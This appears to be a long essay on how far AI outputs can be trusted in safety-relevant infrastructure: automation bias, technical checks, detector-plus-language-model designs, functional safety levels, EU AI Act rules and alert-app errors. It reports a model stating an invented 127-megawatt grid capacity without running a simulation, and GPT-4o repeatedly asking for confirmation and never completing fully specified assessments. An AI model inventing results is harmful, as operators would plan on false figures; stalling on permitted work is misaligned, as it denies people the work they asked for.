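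The fourth premise, that the person is free to disagree, also needs qualifying. Anyone who doubts a gun alert can decline to pass it on, but they would be blamed far more for ignoring a real gun than for making an unnecessary call. A principal who believes the alert is still active therefore has a strong reason to report it. A grid operator who receives a fire alarm from a substation faces similar pressure.

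The case also resembles the base-rate example. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it then sent to the schools required a call to police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than 1 in 2,500 flagged objects needed police. The monitoring therefore removed most of the flags that didn't need police, which counts in favour of human review. Matthews points out that some of the alerts that didn't require police involved replica weapons or objects worth a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes about guns.

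Four students filed a lawsuit on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. The suit alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. Even if that is true, a single alert can't show whether the software's probabilities are calibrated. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page, the students want a court to bar the county and its schools from using the system until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review.

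### Stated uncertainty and explanations

If people can't tell when to doubt an AI statement, the software could show them how uncertain the statement is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious, deliberately inserted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour. It scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

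This is encouraging, though the true benefit could be small. We also can't tell from the trial how much of the effect came from the benchmark figure and how much from the traffic light. The rating was an average from three models of different families, so it didn't depend on ChatGPT's confidence in its own answer. But the models had correct information about the patients. If they all received the same false pressure reading, they might all show a green light for Zone 7.

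*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an earlier experiment with a decision-support system, found that showing people the system's own confidence was less useful. When the system stated low confidence, people rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also accepted less of its right advice. Overall, the confidence information had no net effect. But when people saw the reasoning behind the advice, they used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload.

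That result is hard to reconcile with the nursing study, in which explanations had little effect. The screen design may be one reason, since a large red bar could have drawn attention away from the nurses' notes. *Cognitive reshaping* also cites evidence that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. CISA recommends that operators request explanations, but calls it an open question whether current techniques are adequate for operational technology.

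An explanation may even make an upstream fault harder to catch. "Zone 7 is stable because pressure has stayed at 5.0 bar all night" accurately describes the data the model received, and it sounds more convincing than "Zone 7 is stable" alone. The supervisor would have a reason to send somebody to look if the message instead said "One sensor, unchanged to two decimal places since 02:10".

### Other sensors, manual skills and written procedures

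CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors, such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings, or against their own senses. Staff should also know what to do if the output is wrong. Of CISA's remedies for overreliance, these checks have the strongest support because they provide the independent evidence that the first premise requires. A person with only one channel, like Klymenko's detectors, can't tell a drifting sensor from a real change.

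People also have to use the second sensor. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when this took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. People will therefore probably catch more errors if the second reading is on the same screen as the AI statement than if they have to make a phone call to get it.

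CISA's second remedy is to maintain manual skills, because staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the ability to work without it. There is less evidence for this loss, and some of it comes from chess. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles. In Knowledge at Wharton's version of the article, the researchers warn that even highly accurate advice on what to do can leave people less prepared to decide alone later. An AI system that only informs operators might do less damage because they still have to choose an action, but their skill at interpreting raw readings could fade in the same way.

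The people who gain most from AI may also be the least able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions significantly helped less-experienced physicians but didn't improve specialists' performance. Biased suggestions sharply reduced the gains. A utility that hires fewer experienced operators because AI makes new ones productive could end up with fewer of the people most likely to notice the AI's mistakes.

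Averages can also hide big differences between individuals. *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* found over-reliance in only some participants. It compares this with an earlier submarine simulation in which automated assistance improved some judgments but reduced people's awareness of the overall situation, which a manager who looked only at those judgments would miss.

CISA's third remedy is written procedures. Baltimore County had one, but the principal didn't follow it. This isn't strong evidence against procedures, because it's unclear how well staff knew this one. Investigators heard that administrators had received training in person, but couldn't verify it because nobody provided attendance logs. The inspector general recommended training twice a year, a review of how many people receive alerts, and use of the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone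 sees an alert in the same format. Switching to the app seems especially useful because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering a rule at a frightening moment.

Evidence for training in general is mixed. The physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but the study had no untrained group to show how much the training helped. Evidence from control rooms is scarcer. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) tested 92 people, most of them young and trained in chemical engineering, in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Four groups received different levels of support, from a basic alarm system to an AI assistant. This design can show whether support helps, but a test of human review would also need to compare how people respond to right and wrong advice.

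Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together, with the AI performing well, moderately and badly. A utility could add false readings to an ordinary shift in a simulator and count how many the staff catch. By the calculation used for rare navigation failures, 59 independent drills without a miss would show with 95% confidence that staff miss fewer than 5% of such errors. The drills would have to be unannounced, because an operator who knows that one reading is false will check them all.

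## What technical checks can and cannot catch

Software can check every reading on every shift, which no operator has time to do. But each check compares two things that should agree, and it detects an error only if the error makes them differ. The table sorts the common checks by what they compare, with made-up examples.

| What the check compares | An error it catches | An error it must miss |
|---|---|---|
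| Input with its expected range | A pressure of 50 bar in a main that normally runs at 3 to 7 | A sensor stuck at 5.0 bar |
| Output with physical laws | A report that 100 units enter a junction and 115 leave it | Flows that are all 10% too high and still balance |
| Output with its source data | "Pressure fell to 3.2 bar", when the log has no such value | "Pressure is 5.0 bar", copied correctly from the stuck sensor |
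| Repeated outputs with each other | A repair date that changes each time the model writes the report | The same wrong answer every time, because every run uses the stuck sensor |
| Output with an independent system | "No leak", while a separate flow meter shows water escaping | A mistake that both systems share, such as an outdated map of the pipes |

The checks miss the errors in the last column because of what they compare, so better software that makes the same comparisons won't catch them. An engineer has to add a different comparison.

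### How the comparisons fail in practice

Range checks take little computation, but faulty readings often look ordinary. Klymenko's benchmark of sensor faults included a common check that flags readings far from the recent average. It detected only 1 of 227 replays, in which a system resends old readings, because the old readings were normal. Klymenko's own detectors look for exact repetition. They flag six identical readings in a row as a stuck sensor, and four in a row that each match an earlier reading as a replay. On simulated data, the full set of detectors caught over 99% of each type of fault.

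Exact repetition suggests a stuck sensor only if healthy readings vary. A gauge that rounds to 0.1 bar may show 5.0 all night on a steady main, so Klymenko's software switches off its two checks for repetition when a channel often repeats readings. Two of the eight channels recorded from a real rig did so, and detection of stuck sensors fell to 62.5% across the eight.

Checks against physical limits can detect a jump that stays within the normal range, provided it is large compared with the noise. When a sensor's error jumped by five times the noise, Klymenko's software correctly identified the instrument as the cause at least 97% of the time. When the error jumped by twice the noise, the software did so 24% of the time for a tank and 12% for a heated vessel.

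Repeating a question catches answers that vary by chance, but it misses errors that all the runs share, as Bahi and Masrur found with their copies of a forecaster. It may also reveal less as models improve. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents diagnose 90 failures in computer systems three times each. The cheap model GPT-6 Luna got 32 to 36% of cases right in some runs and wrong in others, compared with 7 to 8% for the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol was right far more often, but most of its remaining errors were on cases it got wrong in all three runs.

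Comparison with an independent system is the strongest check, but two systems can use different methods and still rely on the same evidence. *HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested software that classifies alarms in a simulated water network as cyberattacks, physical faults, unusual but normal operation, or faulty sensors. A fast AI model called Jev and a set of hand-written rules each judged every alarm. If both chose the same harmless verdict (normal operation or a faulty sensor), the software accepted it. Otherwise, it sent the case to a larger language model.

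In a test with new kinds of events, the two judges, working from the same evidence, settled 76 of 200 cases by agreeing. Those cases included 21 attacks and 10 pumps that had shut down. Overall accuracy was no lower than when every case went to the larger model, partly because the larger model itself recognised few of these attacks.

### Detectors decide and a language model explains

A control room could combine several of these checks by letting conventional detectors reach the verdict and using a language model only to explain it. Klymenko's experiment with plain-language explanations, run in October 2026, tested this arrangement on 260 simulated incidents, 20 for each of 13 types of fault. The detectors decided whether the process had changed, the instrument had failed or the data path had corrupted the reading. They could also return "undetermined". A language model then received the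 verdict and its evidence, and software showed the model's explanation to the operator only if it passed six rules:

1. The reply has a fixed format, with a cause, an explanation and a suggested next check.
2. The cause is the one the detectors chose.
3. Every number in the explanation occurs in the facts supplied, exactly or rounded.
4. The next check comes from a short list for that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause.
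6. The explanation has at most 80 words.

For the third rule, a number x written with d decimal places passes if the facts contain a number a such that

|x − a| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

If the facts contain 4.63 bar, the check accepts "4.6", which is off by 0.03, but rejects "4.7", which is off by 0.07, because the limit is 0.05. If an explanation breaks any rule or the model doesn't respond, the operator gets a standard text with the verdict, two lines of evidence, the times and a next check. In 40 tests with a failing model server, the standard text always appeared within 10.3 seconds.

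Klymenko generated 1,300 explanations with four models, running one of them through two software frameworks. Of these, 1,296 passed. The other four, all from one model, lacked a closing bracket. In separate runs, Klymenko asked the models to find the cause themselves, first from the detectors' evidence without the verdict and then from the raw readings.

| Model | Right cause, from evidence | Right cause, from raw readings | Accepted explanations that quote a measurement | Median time to explain |
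|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 51.5% | 37.7% | 13.8% | 0.23 s |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 59.2% | 38.1% | 15.0% | 0.47 s |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 46.5% | 5.4% | 44.9% | 0.61 s |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 52.3% | 41.2% | 64.6% | 14.7 s |

The detectors were right in 90.0% of the same incidents. The models' scores on raw readings are even weaker than they look, because Llama blamed the instrument in 258 of the 260 incidents and the smaller Qwen model did so in 259. A program that always answered "instrument" would score 38.5%, since 100 of the 260 were instrument faults.

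The second rule requires each explanation to match the detectors' verdict, but none of the rules ensures that the verdict is true. The verdict was wrong in 26 incidents, so every accepted explanation of those incidents stated the wrong cause. Twenty of the 26 were instrument faults, probably most of them slow drifts, which the detectors can't distinguish from a real change with only one sensor. When a sensor has drifted, an operator could therefore read that the pressure in a main has fallen, along with accurate figures and a sensible suggestion for what to check.

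Letting the models overrule the detectors would have made the results worse. Three of the models found the true cause in only 1 of the 26 incidents. The smaller Qwen model found it in 9 but also disagreed with 89 of the detectors' 234 correct verdicts.

The rules also miss some wording errors. Klymenko read 50 accepted explanations and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. The other four came from the smaller Qwen model, and three of them described growing noise as a bias. Two more explanations gave the 40 seconds between the first alarm and the verdict as the time a sensor had been stuck. The number passed the third rule because it appeared in the facts, even though the explanations misstated what it measured.

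This is good evidence that a language model can write explanations without changing the verdict. The evidence that models shouldn't reach the verdict is narrower, because all four models were small enough to run on one graphics card and the incidents were simulated. Klymenko designed both the detectors and the benchmark, so the benchmark may favour the detectors. Klymenko was also the only person who rated the explanations, and the study didn't test whether operators find faithful explanations useful.

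### Grid-Mind's rules against invented numbers

In Klymenko's arrangement the model receives all its numbers in advance, but an assistant that answers open questions has to obtain them and may invent one instead. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an assistant that assesses requests to connect new power stations and large consumers to a grid. A language model chooses among eleven tools, and simulation software does the calculations. During development, someone asked how much load one point on a test grid could take. DeepSeek-R1 answered about 127 megawatts without running a simulation. The correct limit was 3.9 megawatts, so a company that believed the answer could plan a factory needing more than 30 times the available power.

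Grid-Mind now has three layers of protection:

- Instructions tell the model never to state a specific value for the grid unless it comes from a simulation in the current conversation or a published standard.
- A program recognises questions about capacity by their wording and runs the calculation itself. It simulates a connection halfway up the possible range, keeps the half that contains the limit, and repeats. About nine rounds narrow a range of 0 to 500 megawatts to within 1 megawatt.
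- Another program scans the finished answer for patterns such as a number followed by "MW". If no analysis tool ran while the model was preparing that answer, it adds a warning.

The second layer is the strongest because it doesn't rely on the model to follow an instruction, but it covers only questions it recognises. The third is weaker than Klymenko's number rule because it checks whether a tool ran, not whether the number came from it, so a miscopied result passes. Shamseldein also warns that the scanner may miss a figure in more conversational wording.

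The tests don't show that the last two layers prevent invented numbers. Shamseldein asked each of two models eight capacity questions, with and without those layers. Both models used the right tool every time, and the scanner found no invented numbers in either condition. The instructions stayed on throughout, so they may partly explain this result. Even with no failures in eight trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 31%, at 95% confidence. The clearest measured benefit of the layers was speed, as DeepSeek-R1's average response time fell from 94 to 28 seconds.

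Even a number that really comes from a simulation can mislead. Shamseldein observed a model call results from earlier in the same conversation "historical studies", which made one calculation sound like independent support for another. A simulation, like the solver that helped GPT-5.4 on PS-HalluBench, also gives the right answer only if its grid data are correct.

### Integrity against availability

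Strict checks reduce false statements, but they also block true ones. Suppose two assistants monitor water mains for bursts, and 100 bursts occur. Assistant A, which always answers, correctly reports 90 of them and reports "no leak" for the other ten. Assistant B, which answers only if all its checks pass, correctly reports 49, reports "no leak" for one and gives no answer for the other 50.

B has more integrity, since it misleads people a tenth as often. Whether B is safer depends on what people do when it gives no answer. If someone always inspects the main when there is no answer, one burst goes unnoticed with B and ten with A. If nobody reacts, 51 go unnoticed with B. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators assumed that no alarms from their software meant no problems, so an assistant that abstains should display a message that it has abstained instead of leaving the space blank.

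Abstention is also most likely under unusual conditions, when operators need information most. If storms make up 1% of all hours, an assistant that abstains in 60% of storm hours and 1% of ordinary hours is available 98.4% of the time over the year, yet gives no answer in most storm hours. A buyer should therefore ask for a separate figure for availability during storms.

In an extreme case from Grid-Mind's tests, GPT-4o received eight requests that supplied every detail needed for an assessment. It invented no results, but it kept asking for confirmation and never ran an assessment. Shamseldein had tightened the rules on missing details, which raised correct handling of incomplete requests from 13.3% to 100%. With DeepSeek-V3, however, the assistant still mishandled 3 of the 8 complete requests for new loads. Shamseldein attributes most errors in handling complete and unusual requests to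 the cautious policy of asking for more detail. A fix for invented speech transcripts had a similar drawback, because it also discarded a tenth of clear speech.

A poor check can be worse than none. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested how AI agents respond to 20 fault scenarios in a simulated chemical plant. With no agent intervening, the plant stopped in 18 of them. With an agent using the small model Llama 3.2, it stopped in 13. Adding fixed rules, which checked whether an action had supporting evidence and fell within the agent's authority, cut this to 7. When a language model judged the actions instead, the plant stopped in 15, two more than with no check. The experiment tested actions rather than information, but a utility that uses one language model to approve another's statements should also compare results with and without the check.

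Waiting for more evidence also delays the alert. Klymenko's detectors collect 40 readings, one per second, after the first sign of trouble. With 20 readings, they identified 88.7% of causes correctly and typically took 23 seconds. With 40, they identified 91.2% and took 43 seconds. With 80, they took 83 seconds and were no more accurate. The best number of readings depends on how soon the alert is needed. An extra 20 seconds hardly matters for a slow leak, but it is far too long for an aircraft about to land.

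Software can sometimes give a partial answer when it can't give a full one. Klymenko's standard text gives the operator the verdict even when the model's explanation fails. An assistant that can't verify the current pressure could similarly show the last verified reading and its time. Shamseldein's default is to abstain and pass the question to a person. That is sensible for connection requests, which can wait, but during a storm the people who receive the questions are likely to be busy too.

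### The case for letting stronger models judge signals

Klymenko's detectors beat small models, but the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. The main argument for letting these models judge signals directly is that fixed rules work only for faults their designers expected. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) found that the best simple rule for picking out the cause of a failure changed from one system to the next. The rule that did best on heating and ventilation data scored zero on one set of software failures. A language model with the same settings everywhere matched or beat every rule on five of six benchmarks.

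Bi and colleagues provide the strongest support. They gave models data from 90 failures in cloud, banking, telecommunications and other systems, and let the models decide what to examine. With the coding agent Codex, which lets a model write its own analysis programs, GPT-6.1 Sol named the right cause first in 87.0% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 86.7%. Seven statistical and causal methods scored between 6 and 39%. Published AI agents that follow partly fixed procedures scored 16 to 53%, though with cheaper models. When those models were free to decide what to examine, they still averaged 65 to 77%.

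One case shows why giving the models more freedom helped. A stock-keeping service became unreachable, so it received no requests and produced no errors. Two statistical methods that looked for rising measurements ranked the service's falling request count second to last among 373. One published agent followed a procedure that didn't include reading the logs. The freer models read them, found hundreds of refused connections to the service and identified it as the cause.

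However, every case in this test contained a fault, and Bi and colleagues removed cases in which they could find no evidence of one. The 87% therefore doesn't show how often a model would raise a false alarm in a healthy system. *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (Hè and Apostolaki, 2026) included 40 healthy states of a simulated computer network. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 reported a fault in almost all of them. Giving the models access to a solver that applies checked rules about the network cut false alarms to between a third and a half of that level. It also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating real faults from 0.672 to 0.757, where 1 is perfect. Hè and Apostolaki warn that the rules must keep up with changes to the network, since a solver with outdated rules can certify something that is no longer true.

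Results on physical systems are more mixed. Kong and Youssef (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, found that an off-the-shelf model spotted attacks in industrial network traffic roughly as well as specially trained detectors. But in *FactoryBench* (2026), a test on robot data, the best score for naming a fault's cause and giving a full repair procedure was 21.5%, achieved by GPT-5.1, which is now an old model.

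In Mu and colleagues' water network, two large language models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.64 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the hand-written rules averaged 0.59 on familiar kinds of events and 0.50 on new ones. A conventional classifier trained on 200 labelled events scored highest on familiar kinds, at 0.91, but fell to about 0.24 on kinds left out of its training data. Few utilities have even 50 labelled attacks to train on, which favours the language models. However, the language models typically took 31 to 46 seconds per decision, so a single copy would need more than eight hours to judge the 1,000 alarms a grid can produce in an hour. They also received the results of ten conventional consistency checks, so their scores don't measure how well they would do with raw readings alone.

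A strong model might do best by combining its own judgment with a conventional detector's. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested this with seven recent models on 150 runs of a widely used chemical plant simulation. Each model diagnosed the fault from a numerical summary, then again after seeing the diagnosis from a simple statistical program trained on such faults.

| Who decides | Right diagnosis |
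|---|---|
| Language models alone, average | 64.7% |
| Language models shown the specialist's verdict, average | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Perfect choice between model and specialist, average | 92.8% |

On average, putting a language model above the specialist gave worse results than using the specialist alone. The models' main mistake was ignoring correct advice. They stayed wrong in 140 of the 295 cases where only the specialist was right, and were misled in 15 of the 99 cases where only the model was right. Telling the models to weigh both sources and not defer automatically reduced the cases where they were misled to 6, but raised the cases where they ignored correct advice to 161. Kim's prompt said the specialist's verdict was not physical evidence, which may have encouraged the models to discount it.

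Claude Opus 5.5 matched the specialist's 83.3% without help, so Klymenko's finding about small models doesn't apply to every model. But Opus rejected all 15 of the specialist's useful corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of them, but it also abandoned 9 of its 12 correct diagnoses when the specialist was wrong. A utility that already has a good detector should therefore compare the combined system with that detector, because comparing it with the language model alone would make the combination look like an improvement.

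A stronger model still can't tell sensor drift from a real change if it has only that sensor's readings. Its advantage is that it can check other sources, as the models did when they read the logs in Bi and colleagues' case. With access to flow meter readings and a repair log, a frontier model might find that the pressure sensor in Zone 7 has drifted.

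## How safety-relevant and commercial uses differ

A model's false alert about a worn pump bearing may lead a utility to replace a part unnecessarily, but a false reading that the chlorine level in drinking water is fine may let people fall ill before anyone finds out. The table separates commercial uses from safety-relevant ones by five features, though many real uses fall between the two.

| | Commercial use | Safety-relevant use |
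|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a false statement | Lost money or worse service | Injury, death or physical damage |
| Time to recover | Days or weeks | Seconds to hours, and some harm is permanent |
| Who bears the loss | Mostly the company that chose the tool | Mostly people who had no say in the choice |
| Duty to warn | Whatever the contract requires | The operator has to warn people while they can still act |
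| Proof of reliability | The buyer can try the tool and see | The operator needs evidence before relying on the tool |

The table leaves out the model because the same model that predicts pipe bursts could help a utility plan its repair budget and help a hospital decide whether to fill its emergency tanks.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists use a simple rule to decide when a forecast justifies action. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avoid, and p the probability of the harm. Acting costs C whatever happens, while doing nothing costs p × L on average. So it pays to act when

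p > C / L

Suppose a model estimates that two water mains each have a 2% chance of bursting tonight, and sending a crew to prevent either burst costs $1,000. One main runs under a car park and the other supplies a hospital.

| | Car park | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Loss the crew would avoid | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| C/L | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average loss if nobody goes | $200 | $20,000 |
| Right decision at 2% | Stay | Send the crew |

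Suppose a language model summarises the 2% as "normal", and the supervisor sends nobody. For the car park this changes nothing, because 2% is below the 10% threshold and the supervisor would not have sent a crew anyway. For the hospital it leads to the wrong decision, which costs $19,000 more on average than sending the crew.

The word "normal" therefore depends on a threshold that the summary's designer chose, perhaps without knowing about the hospital. If the summary gives the 2% figure instead, each reader can apply their own threshold.

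A lower threshold also requires more evidence. Under the 3/p formula used for rare navigation failures, the utility needs, for the car park, about 30 "normal" nights without a burst and, for the hospital, about 3,000.

Under this rule, if C/L is 0.1%, it is worth acting on a safety alarm that is wrong 998 times in 1,000. Such alarms cause alarm fatigue, so C should include the attention each false alarm takes up. If including this raised the cost of a call-out from $1,000 to $5,000, the hospital's threshold would rise to 0.5%, and a 2% risk would still justify sending the crew.

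The rule also assumes that whoever pays C would otherwise suffer L. If the utility would bear only $5,000 of the hospital's million-dollar loss, and patients and insurers would bear the rest, then C/L is 20% for the utility, and it saves money by doing nothing. I think this is the best reason to impose a duty to warn, because without one, a rational company with a perfectly calibrated model could still leave the hospital at risk.

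### Early replacement and safety alarms

CISA's guidance includes a fictional business case in which a company wants to use AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company aims to reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to make its equipment 10% more effective overall. The only risk the case lists for incorrect predictions is that the company might replace equipment too early.

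Replacing a part too early because of a false alarm is a commercial error. The company loses some of the part's useful life, bears the cost itself and has weeks to get a second opinion. The example requires false alarms to be rare, which makes sense when each one could lead to an unnecessary replacement.

A chlorine gas detector at a water works needs the opposite priority. A false alarm leads to an evacuation and perhaps an hour's lost work, while a missed leak can kill somebody within minutes. Engineers should therefore accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer leaks.

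The generator example leaves out failures that the model doesn't predict. At first these hardly matter, because the company is no worse off than it was without AI predictions. But if it saves its 15% by inspecting the generator less often, a missed prediction matters more, because there are fewer chances to catch the fault. And if the generator is a hospital's backup supply, the same model has a safety-relevant use, with no change to its code.

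### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to prevent physical harm. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target failure rate. The form of the target depends on whether a function operates rarely (about once a year or less) or is in frequent or constant use.

| Level | Rare use: chance of failure when needed | Frequent use: dangerous failures per hour |
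|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a whole safety function rather than to one device. Suppose a tank has a switch that detects high water, a controller that reads the switch and a valve that shuts off the inflow. If each fails 0.5% of the times it is needed, each is good enough for SIL 2. But the tank overflows if any of the three fails, which happens about 1.5% of the times they are needed, so the whole function reaches only SIL 1.

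The same calculation applies to a chain that includes an AI system and a person. Process engineers commonly assume that a trained operator fails to respond correctly to about one alarm in ten. If an AI summary also leaves out 5% of the important alarms, the chance that the operator sees an important alarm and responds correctly is 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%. The chain fails 14.5% of the time, which is too often to meet even SIL 1.

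Current models aren't obviously close to these targets on their own. In Kim's test on a simulated chemical plant, Claude Opus 5.5 diagnosed the fault correctly in 83.3% of runs. The comparison is rough, because naming a fault is harder than closing a valve when water reaches a mark, but an error rate of one in six is above the limit for SIL 1. A better score wouldn't be enough to meet the standard, which also covers how engineers designed and checked the software. It does so because software doesn't wear out at random like a valve, and the same input can make it fail every time.

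### Should language models inform safety decisions?

CISA says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT), because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate, giving operators false information. CISA warns that false information can lead to unsafe operating conditions, damaged equipment and halted production. Its guidance is voluntary.

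The second reason covers more than CISA's conclusion does, because a false summary can cause an accident even if a person makes every decision.

Banning language models from informing safety decisions would withhold true information as well as false. Suppose 100 dangerous faults occur during floods of alarms, and operators without an AI assistant notice 60 of them. With an assistant, they act on every fault it flags, but it flags only some. The number they catch in total then depends on whether they keep checking for the others as carefully as before.

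| Faults the assistant flags | Caught if operators keep checking | Caught if they stop checking |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 96 | 90 |
| 50 of 100 | 80 | 50 |

If operators keep checking for faults themselves, even a poor assistant helps, because it only adds warnings. If they stop checking, the assistant improves safety only if it finds more faults than they would have found alone. An assistant can therefore improve safety without meeting any safety integrity level (SIL) target, provided that operators don't assume that no warning means no fault.

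This suggests that a language model should be allowed to add a warning, but not to cancel one or be the only basis for an all-clear. Such a rule is more useful than a ban. The model could output "Pressure in Zone 7 looks odd, please check," but "Zone 7 is stable" would need support from something else. A model that raises too many warnings will still wear people out. The operator also needs equipment that works without the model, such as the valve that shuts at high water. CISA similarly wants every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

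### EU rules as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028.

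One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

The amendments also changed what counts as a safety component. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience doesn't count. This exclusion depends mostly on what the provider intends, but AI whose failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety" still counts.

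It is less clear how this applies to systems that only supply information. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, exclude AI that is "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented" and doesn't directly protect the infrastructure. Yet several of the draft's high-risk examples only supply information.

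| High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|
| Finding anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdowns | Warning a grid control centre of a likely outage, as one of several safeguards |
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Forecasting demand for electricity |
| Translating live between a transport control centre and drivers | Predicting maintenance needs for a gas pipeline with independent safety systems |

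The examples in the first row are very similar, differing mainly in whether other safeguards would prevent the harm if the AI failed. The European Commission sensibly tells readers to consider whether a backup exists. But it also defends the draft's treatment of the outage warning by pointing out that a wrong warning creates no outage. This argument covers only false alarms. If the system misses an outage that operators relied on it to predict, they lose the chance to switch loads in time.

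Having a person in the loop doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. The draft states that human involvement can't change a system's intended purpose, although it can help show that the system does only a narrow or preparatory task, which may be exempt.

Two other limits on the category have little to do with how dangerous an error would be. It covers only operators that a member state has formally identified as critical, so the same pressure monitor could be high-risk at one water company but not at its neighbour. It also excludes the nuclear-specific parts of power stations, which other laws cover. The draft predates the July amendments, so some of its examples may not meet the new test based on consequences.

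### A market forecast that reaches the control room

The Commission's draft includes a commercial forecast that could affect operations. A human-supervised AI system predicts whether a grid will have too much or too little power in each 15-minute interval. The grid operator uses the forecasts for planning, and electricity trading companies react to them. The draft acknowledges that an error could mislead both groups, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. It still classifies the system as not high-risk, because there is no direct link between the system and the harm.

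A made-up example shows how the harm could happen anyway. Suppose 100 companies each misjudge how much power to supply by about 10 megawatts. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the total error is typically about 10 × √100 = 100 megawatts. A grid operator with 800 megawatts in reserve could easily cover that. But if all 100 companies rely on the same false forecast of a surplus, each supplies 10 megawatts too little, and the grid is 1,000 megawatts short, which is more than the reserve can cover.

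A forecast error of up to 800 megawatts costs money. With a larger error, some customers may lose power, and a few of them may depend on medical equipment at home. No single company would have reason to treat the forecast as safety information, since its own error was only 10 megawatts. Only the grid operator can see the total, so it should probably treat a widely used forecast as safety-relevant, whatever the forecast's legal category. The test based on consequences could support that view, but the draft's requirement of a direct link counts against it.

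### CrimeRadar and Citizen

CrimeRadar is a free app that listens to police and fire radio, converts the speech to text and uses AI to write alerts for the public. During the 2025 holiday season, an officer in Bend, Oregon, was at "Shop with a Cop", a charity event where officers take children shopping for toys. The app turned the event's name into "shot with a cop". In *AI Is Mangling Police Radio Chatter, Posting It Online as Ridiculous Misinformation*, Tangermann reports that Sheila Miller, a Bend police spokeswoman, said the alert suggested an officer had been shot, which was frightening for police families.

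Legally, CrimeRadar is a consumer product, and its alerts carry a disclaimer that they aren't official reports. But people use it as safety information, and the company encourages them to. The company told the Athol Daily News that the app helps users avoid areas with ongoing incidents, and in Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO*, it described its goal as making communities safer. The claim that the alerts help people avoid danger is hard to reconcile with the position that nobody should act on them without checking.

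Police have had to respond to the app's errors. In April 2026, CrimeRadar misheard the name of a person at the town hall in Orange, Massachusetts, as "shooter at Town Hall". The alert spread on social media, and a dispatcher in neighbouring Athol told the police chief there, who phoned his counterpart in Orange to ask about an active shooting. CrimeRadar sends some sensitive incidents to human reviewers, but a company spokesperson said this one hadn't met its criteria for escalating high-stakes incidents. Those criteria should cover a reported shooter in a public building.

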